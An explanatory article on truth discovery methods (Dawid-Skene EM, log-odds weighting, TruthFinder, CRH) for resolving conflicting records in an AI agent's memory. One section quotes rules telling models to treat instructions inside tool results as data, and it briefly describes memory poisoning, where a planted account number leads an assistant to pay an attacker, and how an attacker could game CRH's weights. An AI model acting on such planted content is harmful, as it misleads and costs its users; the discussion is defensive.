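# Estimating source reliability and truth together in an AI agent's memory

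## What must an agent do when its memories disagree?

Truth discovery is a family of statistical methods for settling conflicts between sources when nobody has marked which sources are right. The methods estimate how reliable each source is and which of the conflicting values are true, together from the same data. AI agents now face this problem. An agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Many agents keep a long-term memory of what they have learned from many places, and some of those memories conflict.

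An office assistant that serves a small sales team might learn things by five routes: messages from its user, a calendar tool, web search, the team's e-mail, and notes that another agent leaves in a shared folder. In March the user asks it to book trains to a trade fair. The assistant searches its memory and finds two opening days for the fair, 12 May and 14 May, but it still has to book something.

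### How an agent writes and reads its memory

Agent memory is information that a language-model agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent writes, manages and reads records. What the agent reads affects what it does and writes next, so one bad record can do damage for a long time.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its memory after each exchange. A language model reads the two newest messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, then picks out candidate facts worth keeping. For each candidate, the system retrieves the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. The model then chooses whether to add the candidate as a new memory, use it to extend an old one, delete an old memory that the candidate contradicts,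 or do nothing.

To answer a question, the agent searches its memory for records close to the question in meaning and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of documents fetched for the question. The original RAG system fetched passages from Wikipedia and did not have to maintain it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that a memory system differs because it must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete.

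Most systems also consolidate, merging or summarising raw records into shorter facts. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three different days, and the agent condenses the three events into one record of the user's preference. That record may no longer show who supplied the information or when, so Du recommends tagging every record with its time and source. Memory systems vary a good deal in what they keep. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, gave four memory systems long series of dialogues with planted conflicts. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and MemOS in 46.2%. If one side of a conflict is missing from the store, the agent cannot tell that the conflict existed.

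### The claims table

Suppose the office assistant has kept everything. A fact is a question with a true value, such as which day the fair opens. A claim is the value one source states for one fact. The source is the person, site, sensor or program that originated the claim, and the channel is the route it took to the agent. One channel can carry claims from many sources. The team's e-mail, for example, carries claims from the fair's organiser, a dozen colleagues and any stranger who has the address. A source's reliability is the probability that its claim is correct.

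Truth discovery starts from a table with a row for each fact and a column for each source. In the invented example below, each of the assistant's channels counts as a single source for simplicity.

| Fact | User | Calendar | Web | E-mail | Other agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the budget review | 10:00 | 10:00 | – | 9:00 | 10:00 |
| City of the client's head office | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds | York | York |
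| Last day to register for the fair | 3 April | 3 April | 1 April | 3 April | 1 April |
| Supplier's contact person | Osei | – | Marsh | Osei | Pratt |
| Hall of the team's stand | Hall 2 | Hall 2 | Hall 5 | Hall 5 | Hall 2 |
| Opening day of the fair | 12 May | 12 May | 14 May | 14 May | 14 May |

The true values are 10:00, Leeds, 3 April, Osei, Hall 2 and 12 May, but the assistant does not know them. A dash means the source made no claim. Gaps are normal. For example, a web search will not turn up the time of an internal meeting.

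The table assumes that each fact has one true value. This assumption is safer for the opening day of a trade fair than for a person's preferences. Yang, Xu and colleagues built their test from cases such as a preference that holds in one setting but not in another. Both records are then correct, so a method that accepts one and rejects the other is wrong whichever it picks.

### Three simple rules

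The commonest rule is to keep the newest value. Most memory frameworks work this way according to *RegimeCouncil* (2026): once a correction with a timestamp arrives, the store overwrites the old entry or changes its rank. Du also advises preferring the newest record, and for an address that changed in 2024 this is plainly right. The rule fails when the newest claim is a late copy of an old mistake. Say that the user gives the assistant the correct day, 12 May, on Monday, and that on Wednesday the other agent files a note with 14 May, taken from an old newsletter. The note wins. In Mem0 the model could go further and delete the user's statement, as a memory that new information contradicts, and then nothing remains to argue with the note. (A second version of Mem0, which stores memories as a graph, marks the old entry as invalid and keeps it.)

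Majority voting picks the value with the most supporters and ignores dates. It gets five of the six rows right, but on the last row it picks 14 May, by three to two.

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people, each with five records of the same month: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an activity log and a device log. Each record had its own distortions. On questions with three or four possible answers, majority vote was right about 69% of the time. Relying on one source per question, whichever had done best on training data, was right 77.3% of the time. Majority vote can fail when sources share a bias. For example, a planner and a self-report can both overstate how much somebody exercises, and together they outvote an accurate record if the other two are blank.

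Votes among a few sources are also often close. In the 193 context-dependent conflicts that Yang, Xu and colleagues tested, majority vote tied in 28.0% of cases, and the margin was at most one vote in 71.5%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *LatticeMind* that voting selects an output without recording which claim won and which is still contested. Their memory system, which checks for contradictions as it writes and keeps a status for each item, reached an accuracy of 0.97, against 0.61 for the best voting or debating baseline. The test hid the sources' names, so the system could not use their records, and the gain came from examining the claims themselves.

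That result favours letting a language model read everything and decide. Unlike a vote, a model can use dates, wording and common sense. In Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky's simulation, however, the best of four language models reached only 70.0%, even with a prompt that described how each source was biased. Such descriptions added between 0.8 and 5.9 percentage points. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on memories that later events had implicitly made obsolete, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. In one kind of case, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the outdated memory 76.0% of the time when asked directly, but applied the update only 39.0% of the time when given a practical task.

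Stronger models have come out since, so these scores have probably risen. But even a stronger model would have trouble with the trade fair. When the assistant looks up the opening day, it retrieves five short records, two with 12 May and three with 14 May. None of them shows which channels have been wrong before. That evidence is in the table's other rows, about the supplier and the budget review, which a search for the fair's opening day is unlikely to retrieve.

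### The circular problem

A better vote would give more weight to channels that are usually right. In weighted voting, the assistant adds up the weights of the channels that support each value and chooses the value with the largest total. To set the weights, it needs to know how reliable each channel is. It could work that out by counting each channel's mistakes if it knew the true values, but those are what the vote is meant to find.

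Training examples with known answers would help an agent decide which memory to trust. The most accurate method in Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky's simulation, which scored 80.3%, learned each source's typical errors from such examples. An office assistant has no such examples for its own user's calendar and mail.

Truth discovery handles this circularity by starting with a rough guess and repeatedly correcting its estimates of both reliability and truth. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods share the principle that a source gets a high reliability if it often provides true information, and a value has a good chance of being selected as the truth if reliable sources support it. In practice, a program starts with reliability weights for the sources, uses them to choose a value for every fact, recomputes the weights from those values, and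 repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

A crude version runs by hand on the assistant's table. Give all five channels equal weight and take the vote. The result is the right value everywhere except in the last row, where 14 May wins. Now score each channel by the share of its claims that match these choices:

- user, 5 of 6, or 0.83
- calendar, 4 of 5, or 0.80
- e-mail, 3 of 6, or 0.50
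- other agent's notes, 3 of 6, or 0.50
- web, 2 of 5, or 0.40

The second vote weights each channel by its score. 12 May gets 0.83 + 0.80 = 1.63, and 14 May gets 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.40, so the last row changes to the true value. No other row changes. Rescoring the channels gives the user and the calendar 1.00, e-mail and the notes 0.33, and the web 0.20. A third vote changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

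The first five rows set the weights that decided the sixth. In those rows the web, the e-mail and the notes were often wrong, but their errors were scattered and never won a vote, so each mistake lowered the channel's weight. If all three had made the same mistakes, they would have won those votes, and the same arithmetic would have rated them as the reliable channels. The scores measure how much each channel agrees with the others, and whether agreement is a good guide to truth depends on how the errors arise.

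A small table of claims may not be enough to show which source is most reliable. In an example from Li and colleagues, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 list Kenya for Barack Obama and only Source 2 lists Hawaii, while each source lists a different city for Mahatma Gandhi. Li and colleagues show truth discovery following Source 2 on both, and so getting both right where a majority vote fails. But a method that uses only the agreement among sources has equal grounds for following Source 3, which would put George Washington's birth in Maryland, Gandhi's in Mumbai and Obama's in Kenya. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, so swapping Sources 2 and 3 would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged. Choosing between them requires more rows or some outside knowledge.

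The methods come from fields where people had a lot of data but no correct answers to check it against. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates of clinicians who had questioned the same patients and recorded different answers. Crowdsourcing researchers later applied the same idea to the labels that many online workers give the same image or sentence. From the late 2000s, database researchers built methods for websites that contradict one another, for example about who wrote a book.

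### Believing a channel and obeying it

Trusting a channel can mean believing its factual claims or accepting its instructions, and a channel may deserve only one kind of trust. The assistant's user has the right to tell it to book a train but may misremember the date. The calendar may be correct about nearly every meeting, yet the assistant should not take instructions from text in a calendar entry.

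Developers of language models already write rules about who may give instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with the company's own fixed rules first, then developers, then users. Tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated that authority to them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) likewise tells its model to treat instructions inside an e-mail or a search result as information, not commands. It also says the model might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much to trust a particular calendar or colleague's e-mails, which a general document could hardly settle.

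Truth discovery might supply those missing numbers, but it only helps an agent decide what to believe. Channel trust is the weight an agent gives to factual claims from a channel, and it does not give the channel any right to instruct the agent. If web search has been right about two hundred opening times, the assistant has good reason to believe the next one, but no reason to obey a command it finds on a web page. False claims can do harm even if the assistant ignores such commands. If an attacker plants their own account number in the assistant's memory as the supplier's, a form of memory poisoning, the assistant will pay the attacker when the user asks it to pay the supplier.

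## How does Dawid-Skene estimate error rates without an answer key?

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) sets out the oldest method for estimating error rates without an answer key. Its data came from five anaesthetists who read the same forms about 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist went through the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others did so once. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) later reanalysed the data.

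Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true grades nor the anaesthetists' error rates. They could have counted each anaesthetist's errors if they had known the true grades, and they could have worked out each patient's most probable grade by Bayes' rule if they had known the error rates. The office assistant faces the same circular problem.

### The model

The model treats the claims as the outcome of a random process with two sets of unknown numbers. The first, q(k), is the share of facts whose true value is k, such as the share of patients who belong in grade 1. The second is a confusion matrix for each source, a table whose entry Cₛ(k, v) is the probability that source s reports v when the true value is k. Each row covers one true value and adds up to 1, and the entries with v = k are the probabilities of a correct claim.

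Two sources can have very different tables. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the verdicts of five dentists who checked dental X-rays for decay. The first four were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones. The fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones, and was the only one to report decay in 789 of the teeth.

The model also assumes conditional independence: once the truth is fixed, one source's error gives no information about another's. Two good dentists will agree a great deal, because both tend to see what is there, but if one of them misreads a healthy tooth, the other is no more likely than usual to misread it too. Under this assumption the probabilities of the separate claims multiply. If x(i, s) is the value that source s reports for fact i, the probability of the whole table of claims, known as the likelihood, is

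L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ q(k) × ∏ₛ Cₛ(k, x(i, s)) ]

Dawid-Skene estimates the shares and confusion matrices by finding the ones that maximize the likelihood L. For each fact and each possible true value k, it multiplies the share of facts with that value by the probability of each source's claim given k, leaving out sources that made no claim about the fact. Because the true value is unknown, it adds up these products over all possible values. It then multiplies the totals for all the facts to get L.

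### Two steps, repeated

No simple formula gives that maximum, because each factor in the product is a sum over the possible true answers. Dawid and Skene instead used expectation-maximization (EM), which they described as "slow but sure". EM alternates between estimating the hidden truths and re-estimating the sources' error rates.

The E-step takes the current error rates as correct and computes T(i, k), the probability that fact i has the true value k:

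T(i, k) = q(k) × ∏ₛ Cₛ(k, x(i, s)) ÷ Σₘ [ q(m) × ∏ₛ Cₛ(m, x(i, s)) ]

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator measures how well the value k accounts for everything the sources reported about fact i, and the denominator sums this quantity over all possible values so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The M-step takes those probabilities as correct and counts. With N facts,

q(k) = Σᵢ T(i, k) ÷ N

Cₛ(k, v) = [ sum of T(i, k) over the facts where s reported v ] ÷ [ sum of T(i, k) over all facts where s made a claim ]

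Dawid-Skene counts correct and incorrect claims as it would if the truth were known, except that it divides each claim among the possible answers according to their probabilities. In the analysis by Pullin and colleagues, the third patient has a 60% chance of belonging in grade 2 and a 40% chance of belonging in grade 1. An anaesthetist's rating of 2 for this patient therefore counts as 0.6 of a correct claim and 0.4 of a claim one grade too high.

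The program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. For the anaesthetists, Pullin and colleagues were nearly certain of the grade for 40 of the 45 patients, and the most common errors were off by one grade.

### From accuracy to voting weight

A full confusion matrix contains many numbers, and a simpler model is often enough. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) analysed a version in which each source has a single accuracy p that stays the same whatever the true value is. Researchers call this the one-coin model because each source behaves like a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p.

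For yes/no facts this model leads straight to a rule for weighted voting. Suppose that yes and no are equally common. If the truth is yes, a source that reports yes does so with probability p, and a source that reports no does so with probability 1 − p. If the truth is no, the two probabilities change places. Dividing the probability of all the claims under yes by their probability under no gives

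(product of p/(1 − p) over the sources that report yes) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the sources that report no)

The logarithm turns the products into sums. Yes is the more probable answer if the yes side has the larger total of

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The right weight for a source is the natural logarithm of its odds of being correct. A source with 50% accuracy is guessing and gets a weight of 0. The weight is 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Three sources with 70% accuracy can therefore outvote one with 90%, but two cannot. A source with accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as evidence for no.

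According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule beats this rule when the sources err independently and their accuracies are known. They did not address truth discovery's situation, where the accuracies are themselves estimates. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for groups of language-model agents. If all the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plain majority vote is optimal.

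With K possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln( (K − 1) × p / (1 − p) ). If a fact has four possible answers, a channel that is right only 40% of the time still gets a positive weight of 0.69, because random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### Ten facts, five channels

An invented example shows the method correcting a majority. Five channels, A to E, report on ten yes/no facts. A and B are always right. C, D and E are each wrong about three facts that the other channels get right, and all three are wrong about fact 10.

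| Facts | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4–6 | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 7–9 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The agent has no answer key, so it starts by scoring each channel against the majority, as with the assistant's table. A and B agree with the majority on nine facts out of ten, since they were outvoted on fact 10. C, D and E agree on seven. The agent uses these shares as its first estimates of accuracy, which give weights of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for A and B, and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the others.

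On fact 10, A and B now have a total weight of 2 × 2.20 = 4.39, against 3 × 0.85 = 2.54 for the three sources that disagree with them, so the right value is chosen. On the other nine facts, four sources, including A and B, already gave the right value, and it still has the most weight.

Without the logarithm, the agent would use the agreement shares themselves as weights, as in the hand calculation on the assistant's table. A and B would then have a combined weight of 1.8 against 2.1 for the opposing sources, so fact 10 and the scores would stay wrong.

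In the next round the agent counts again with the corrected values. A and B are now right on ten out of ten, and C, D and E on six out of ten. The first round had overrated C, D and E because it counted their claim on fact 10 as correct. But an accuracy of 10/10 gives a weight of ln(1/0), which is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary claims to each channel's record before dividing. With one imaginary correct claim and one imaginary wrong one, A and B get 11/12 and a weight of ln 11 = 2.40, while C, D and E get 7/12 and a weight of ln 1.4 = 0.34. On fact 10, A and B now outweigh C, D and E by 4.80 to 1.01. No value changes, so the procedure stops.

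This calculation picks one value for each fact in every round, as does a variant of Dawid-Skene in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018). Ordinary EM keeps a probability for each possible value instead. After the first round, it would give the right value of fact 10 a probability of 86% and the right value of each other fact 99.5%. Before smoothing, the M-step would then estimate an accuracy of 0.98 for A and B and 0.61 for C, D and E. With the same smoothing, the next E-step would raise the probability of the right value of fact 10 to 96%.

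Three channels can all be wrong about the same fact even if their errors are independent, as the model assumes. If each channel errs four times in ten, all three will be wrong together on about 6% of facts, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten facts is nearly a half. Copying, by contrast, can make channels wrong together on fact after fact.

Gao and Zhou compared majority voting and Dawid-Skene theoretically. If most sources guess at random, majority voting can keep making mistakes no matter how many sources there are. Dawid-Skene's error still falls exponentially as sources are added, because it gives the guessers weights near zero. But majority voting is more robust when Dawid-Skene's assumptions are false.

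### Where the algorithm starts and where it gets stuck

EM needs a first guess, and the example used the majority vote. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) calls this the more natural and commonly used choice. It also takes little computation.

The choice matters because the likelihood can have more than one peak. If we reverse all ten estimated truths in the example and replace every accuracy p with 1 − p, A and B are always wrong and C, D and E are wrong six times in ten. The likelihood is exactly the same as before, so even unlimited data can't distinguish the two versions. Gao and Zhou choose between them by assuming that the sources are right more than half the time on average. A majority-vote start also favours that version, since it begins with most sources right on every fact.

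Other peaks fit the claims worse, but EM can still end up on one. Suppose channel C is the calendar, and the agent's developer trusts it completely and starts EM with C's claims as the truth. In the M-step, C is right ten times out of ten, A and B six times, and D and E four times. With an accuracy of 1 for C, any value that contradicts C has a probability of zero, so the next E-step returns C's claims unchanged, as does every later one. The recorded claims are 837 times as probable under the correct solution as under this one, but without smoothing, EM never reaches the correct solution.

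Gao and Zhou recommend keeping every accuracy away from 0 and 1 for this reason. In the calendar example, adding one imaginary correct claim and one imaginary wrong claim per channel is enough, as long as the E-step keeps its probabilities. C's estimated accuracy then falls slightly in each round while A's and B's rise, and by the fifth round the correct value is the most probable on all ten facts. The variant that picks a single value per fact keeps choosing C's values however many rounds it runs. On fact 1, for example, the small positive weights of A and B cancel the small negative weights of D and E, so C's weight of 2.40 alone determines the result.

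Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, proposed a better starting point for EM on large tables. They divide the sources into three groups, measure how often each combination of reports occurs across the groups, and compute rough confusion matrices from those frequencies. EM then refines the matrices. Zhang and colleagues note that each round of EM increases the likelihood, but that EM is likely to reach the right maximum only from a good starting point. They prove that their starting point leads to nearly the best possible error rate under certain conditions on the sources, whereas *HERO* (2026) points out that EM with no known answers need not recover the true error rates.

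### When a channel has made few claims

Most channels in an agent's memory will have short records. After two claims, both apparently right, a new channel has a raw accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Smoothing adds one imaginary right claim and one imaginary wrong claim to the record, which lowers the accuracy to 3/4 and the weight to 1.10. A channel that has been right a hundred times out of a hundred gets a weight of 4.62, so with smoothing a high weight requires a long record.

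Full confusion matrices need far more data. With four possible values, each source has twelve numbers to estimate. Five channels have sixty, but ten facts supply at most fifty claims. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that the full model overfits, meaning its estimates reflect chance patterns in the data, and proposed letting sources share all or part of a confusion matrix. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a milder simplification that keeps one accuracy for each true value and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong values, so each source needs four numbers instead of twelve.

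In Bayesian statistics, the imaginary claims used in smoothing represent a belief about the sources before seeing any data. The software of Pullin and colleagues adds about eight imaginary claims to every row of every confusion matrix, 60% of them correct. This expresses a weak belief that sources are usually right, and it also counts against the reversed solution in which good sources are always wrong. With this setting, the new channel with two correct claims on yes/no facts would get an accuracy of about 0.68 and a weight of 0.75.

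A Bayesian analysis can also give a range for each estimate. Pullin and colleagues estimate that the first anaesthetist recognises a grade-1 patient 86% of the time, with a 90% probability that the true figure lies between 79% and 93%. Plain EM gives only a single value, which tends to be exactly 0 or 1, as happened in the 1979 paper. An agent that relied on such estimates would be too confident about channels it has little data on.

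A hierarchical version of the model estimates each source's error rates partly from those of the other sources. If most sources rarely confuse two particular values, a source with few claims also gets a low estimated rate of confusing them, until its own claims provide evidence to the contrary. Pullin and colleagues report that this version generally predicted better than the original in earlier simulations and examples.

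Known answers also help when an agent has some. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two language models that classified code comments. It estimated the first confusion matrices from 400 human labels, and its smoothing added four times as many imaginary counts for the correct label as for each wrong label.

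### What a single accuracy misses

Suppose an agent wants to know how much its user exercised each week: little, some or a lot. One of its sources is a planner, which lists the workouts the user intended to do. The planner nearly always overstates by one level, unless the true level is already the highest. Its confusion matrix might look like this:

| True level | Planner shows little | Planner shows some | Planner shows a lot |
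|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Some | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A lot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the three levels are equally common, the planner is right one time in three. That is no better than guessing, so the one-accuracy model gives its claims zero weight. With the confusion matrix, those claims are still informative. When the planner shows "some", the user exercised little with a probability of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 90%. When it shows "a lot", the true level is almost certainly "some" or "a lot", but the planner doesn't help distinguish between the two. The agent must learn the matrix from its other sources, such as an activity log that covers enough of the same weeks.

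Even for yes/no facts, a source's two answers can deserve different weights. For example, suppose a calendar shows 95% of the meetings that will take place, but also 60% of those that have been cancelled. An entry in this calendar is weak evidence that the meeting is on, with a weight of ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46. A missing entry is much stronger evidence that the meeting is off, with a weight of ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. Using a single accuracy figure for the calendar would give both the same weight.

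*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that makes diagnoses from very large microscope images. A vision-language model describes one region of a slide at a time, and each description counts as a vote for the diagnosis it best supports. The model often mistakes other cancers for lung cancer. It produces votes for lung in 41% of the regions on slides of ovarian cancer but only 14% on slides of uterine cancer, so a vote for lung is evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer. The agent learned these rates by EM from slides without known diagnoses, and they correlated at 0.78 with the true rates on a set of 30 cancer types. Using the learned rates raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points on three classification tasks. Among the cancer slides on which no region's description favoured the true diagnosis, accuracy rose from 23% to 39%.

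Wong and colleagues started from the guesses of a separate image model. A majority vote would have been a poor starting point, because 44% of the regions on the cancer slides produced votes for one type of lung cancer that only 5% of the slides had. They also counted all the regions of a slide as a single observation, because a model that misreads one region is likely to misread others on the same slide in the same way.

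A confusion matrix requires the same list of possible values for every fact, such as a fixed set of diagnoses, grades or yes/no answers. The opening day of a trade fair and the name of a supplier's contact have different possible values, so knowing that a channel often confuses 12 May with 14 May would not help predict its errors about names. For such facts, an agent can use a single accuracy for each channel or convert the claims into a form with fewer possible values.

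Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, took the second approach with programs written by language models. They had a model write ten programs for the same task and ran them on 300 inputs. Because the outputs could be almost anything, they recorded only whether each program's output matched the most common one for that input. Dawid-Skene then estimated each program's reliability from this table of ones and zeros, without assuming that the most common output was correct. If the most reliable program passed a threshold, it supplied the tests for checking a new solution. On 182 programming problems with GPT-5.2, correct solutions received misleading feedback in an average of 14.0 cases, down from 113.2 with an earlier self-correction method.

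## How do TruthFinder and its successors score sources and claims?

A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of possible values, which websites rarely supply because each book has its own authors and each flight its own departure time. From 2007 onwards, database researchers built methods for websites that still alternate between estimating reliability and estimating truth, but differ in what they estimate about a source and how they score a value. Some also allow a fact to have several true values.

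### TruthFinder

Yin, Han and Yu (2007), in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*, introduced TruthFinder. It gives every website a trust score and every claimed value a confidence score, both between 0 and 1:

trust of a site = mean confidence of the values it reports

confidence of a value = 1 − ∏ (1 − t), multiplied over the sites that report it, where t is a site's trust

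The confidence formula treats a site's trust, t, as the probability that its claim is correct, so 1 − t is the probability that the site is wrong. If sites err independently, the product of their 1 − t values is the probability that all the sites reporting the value are wrong. For example, if two sites with trust 0.9 and 0.8 list the same author for a book, the probability that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the confidence is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

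With hundreds of sites, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so TruthFinder adds logarithms instead. A site with trust t adds −ln(1 − t) to the value's score, so the site with trust 0.9 adds 2.30 and the one with trust 0.8 adds 1.61. The total is 3.91, and 1 − e^(−3.91) is again 0.98.

Similar values can support each other. "A. Smith" is some evidence for "Anna Smith", for example. TruthFinder therefore adds part of the scores of similar values:

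adjusted score of v = score of v + ρ × Σ [ score of v′ × similarity of v′ to v ]

The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this support counts. If one site with trust 0.9 gives "Anna Smith" and the two sites above give "A. Smith", a similarity of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.5 raise the score of "Anna Smith" from 2.30 to 3.87. The support need not be mutual. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) explain in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* that a list of two authors supports a list that adds a third, but the longer list does not support the shorter one.

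Sites also copy from one another. If the site with trust 0.8 took the author's name from the other site, its claim adds nothing and the confidence should stay at 0.9. TruthFinder makes no attempt to find the copies. It multiplies every score by a damping factor γ and turns the result into a confidence with the logistic function, which always lies between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × adjusted score))

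The two sites still produce a confidence of 0.98 with γ = 1, but 0.60 with γ = 0.1, the setting Waguih and Berti-Équille used.

Damping can lead to the wrong answer, as the office assistant's table of six facts shows. If every channel starts with a trust of 0.8, and damping and similarity are left out, 14 May has a slightly higher confidence than 12 May for two rounds because three channels support it. By the third round, the user and the calendar have gained enough trust to put 12 May ahead, which is the right answer. But both dates now have a confidence above 0.99999, although the fair cannot open on both. With damping (γ = 0.1), the trust scores settle between 0.54 and 0.56. The channels then have almost equal weight, so 14 May wins every round, as it did in the majority vote.

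TruthFinder can rate two contradictory dates as almost certain because support for one value does not count against another. In Dawid-Skene, the probabilities of a fact's possible values add up to 1. The two methods also differ in how they weight poor sources. At an accuracy of 90%, TruthFinder's weight of 2.30 is close to the log-odds weight of 2.20. At 50%, the log-odds weight is 0 but TruthFinder's is 0.69, so four sites that guess the answers to yes/no questions can outweigh one site that is right 90% of the time.

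Yin, Han and Yu tested TruthFinder on authors' names from online bookshops. Later researchers reused the data, and their results depend on what counts as a claim. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, point out that the earlier experiments treated each shop's list of authors as a single claim. If two shops list authors a and b, and three shops list a and c, then all five support a, but a vote on whole lists doesn't count that shared support. Zhao and colleagues consider comparisons based on whole lists unfair to voting.

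Their own version had 879 shops and 1,263 books, and they split the lists into separate authors. On 100 books with known authors, majority voting and TruthFinder both scored 88.0%. Voting accepted no false authors but missed 14% of the true ones, because many shops list only the first author. TruthFinder accepted every name that any shop had listed. The cut-off was a confidence of 0.5, which a single shop with a trust above 0.5 is enough to pass under TruthFinder's formula.

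Waguih and Berti-Équille got a better result for TruthFinder on a similar version of the data, with 93.9% accuracy against 86.6% for voting. About 98% of the values each method accepted were correct, but TruthFinder found 92% of the correct values, while voting found only 80%.

### CRH: minimizing weighted disagreement

Judging every claim as simply right or wrong works badly for numbers. If a train journey takes 80 minutes, an estimate of 79 is much better than one of 50. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, proposed a method called Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data (CRH), which handles numbers and categories together. It searches for the truths and source weights that minimize the total weighted distance between the truths and the claims:

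minimize Σₛ wₛ × Lₛ, where Lₛ = Σᵢ d( vᵢ, x(i, s) )

Here vᵢ is the estimated truth of fact i, x(i, s) is source s's claim about that fact, and d is the loss, which measures how far apart they are. For categories, the loss is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. For numbers, it is the absolute or squared difference, divided by the spread of the sources' claims so that losses for facts in different units, such as metres and minutes, are on a similar scale.

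Without a constraint on the weights, the program could keep lowering the total by making them more negative. CRH therefore requires the values of e^(−wₛ) to add up to 1. The program then alternates between two updates.

With the truths fixed, let uₛ = e^(−wₛ). The task is now to minimize −Σₛ Lₛ × ln uₛ while the uₛ add up to 1. At the minimum each uₛ is proportional to the loss Lₛ, so the weight is

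wₛ = −ln( Lₛ ÷ Σᵣ Lᵣ )

With the weights fixed, the truth of each fact is the value with the smallest weighted loss:

vᵢ = the v that minimizes Σₛ wₛ × d( v, x(i, s) )

For categories, this is the winner of a weighted vote. For numbers, it is the weighted mean if the loss is the squared difference, or the weighted median if the loss is the absolute difference. One wildly wrong claim affects the median much less than the mean.

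If three sources have total losses of 1, 3 and 6, their shares of the loss are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which give weights of 2.30, 1.20 and 0.51. In their experiments, Li, Li and colleagues divided by the largest loss instead of the sum. This gives weights of 1.79, 0.69 and 0, so the worst source has no influence. An attacker can exploit either version by staying close to the estimated truth on most facts to gain influence over the rest.

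Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three databases that list the home city and height of five people. The first database is clearly better than the third only once the heights are considered, because the third lists a height of 1.90 m for a man who is 1.72 m tall and 1.85 m for a woman who is 1.62 m. After three rounds the databases' weights are 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01, so the first database's correct answer about where a man called Joe lives now outweighs the other two databases' answers combined. Similarly, an agent could use a channel's errors about prices to judge its claims about names, as long as the channel is about equally reliable on both.

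CRH's gains on real data varied. For weather conditions in 20 US cities, CRH was wrong 37.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for TruthFinder and 48.4% for majority voting. For airport gates, CRH was wrong 8.2% of the time and voting 8.6%, and voting beat all the other truth discovery methods in the comparison. CRH's inventors ran these tests and did not include methods that detect copying.

### The Gaussian Truth Model for numbers

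The Gaussian Truth Model, which Zhao and Han published in 2012, deals only with numbers. It assumes that a source's claims scatter around the truth in a bell curve, which is narrow for a good source and wide for a poor one. In their survey of truth discovery, Li and colleagues use the same bell curve to show how such models work: the centre of the curve is the truth, and the source's weight is 1 divided by the variance. In the simplest version, the program alternates between

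vᵢ = Σₛ wₛ × x(i, s) ÷ Σₛ wₛ

1 ÷ wₛ = mean of ( x(i, s) − vᵢ )² over the facts that s reports

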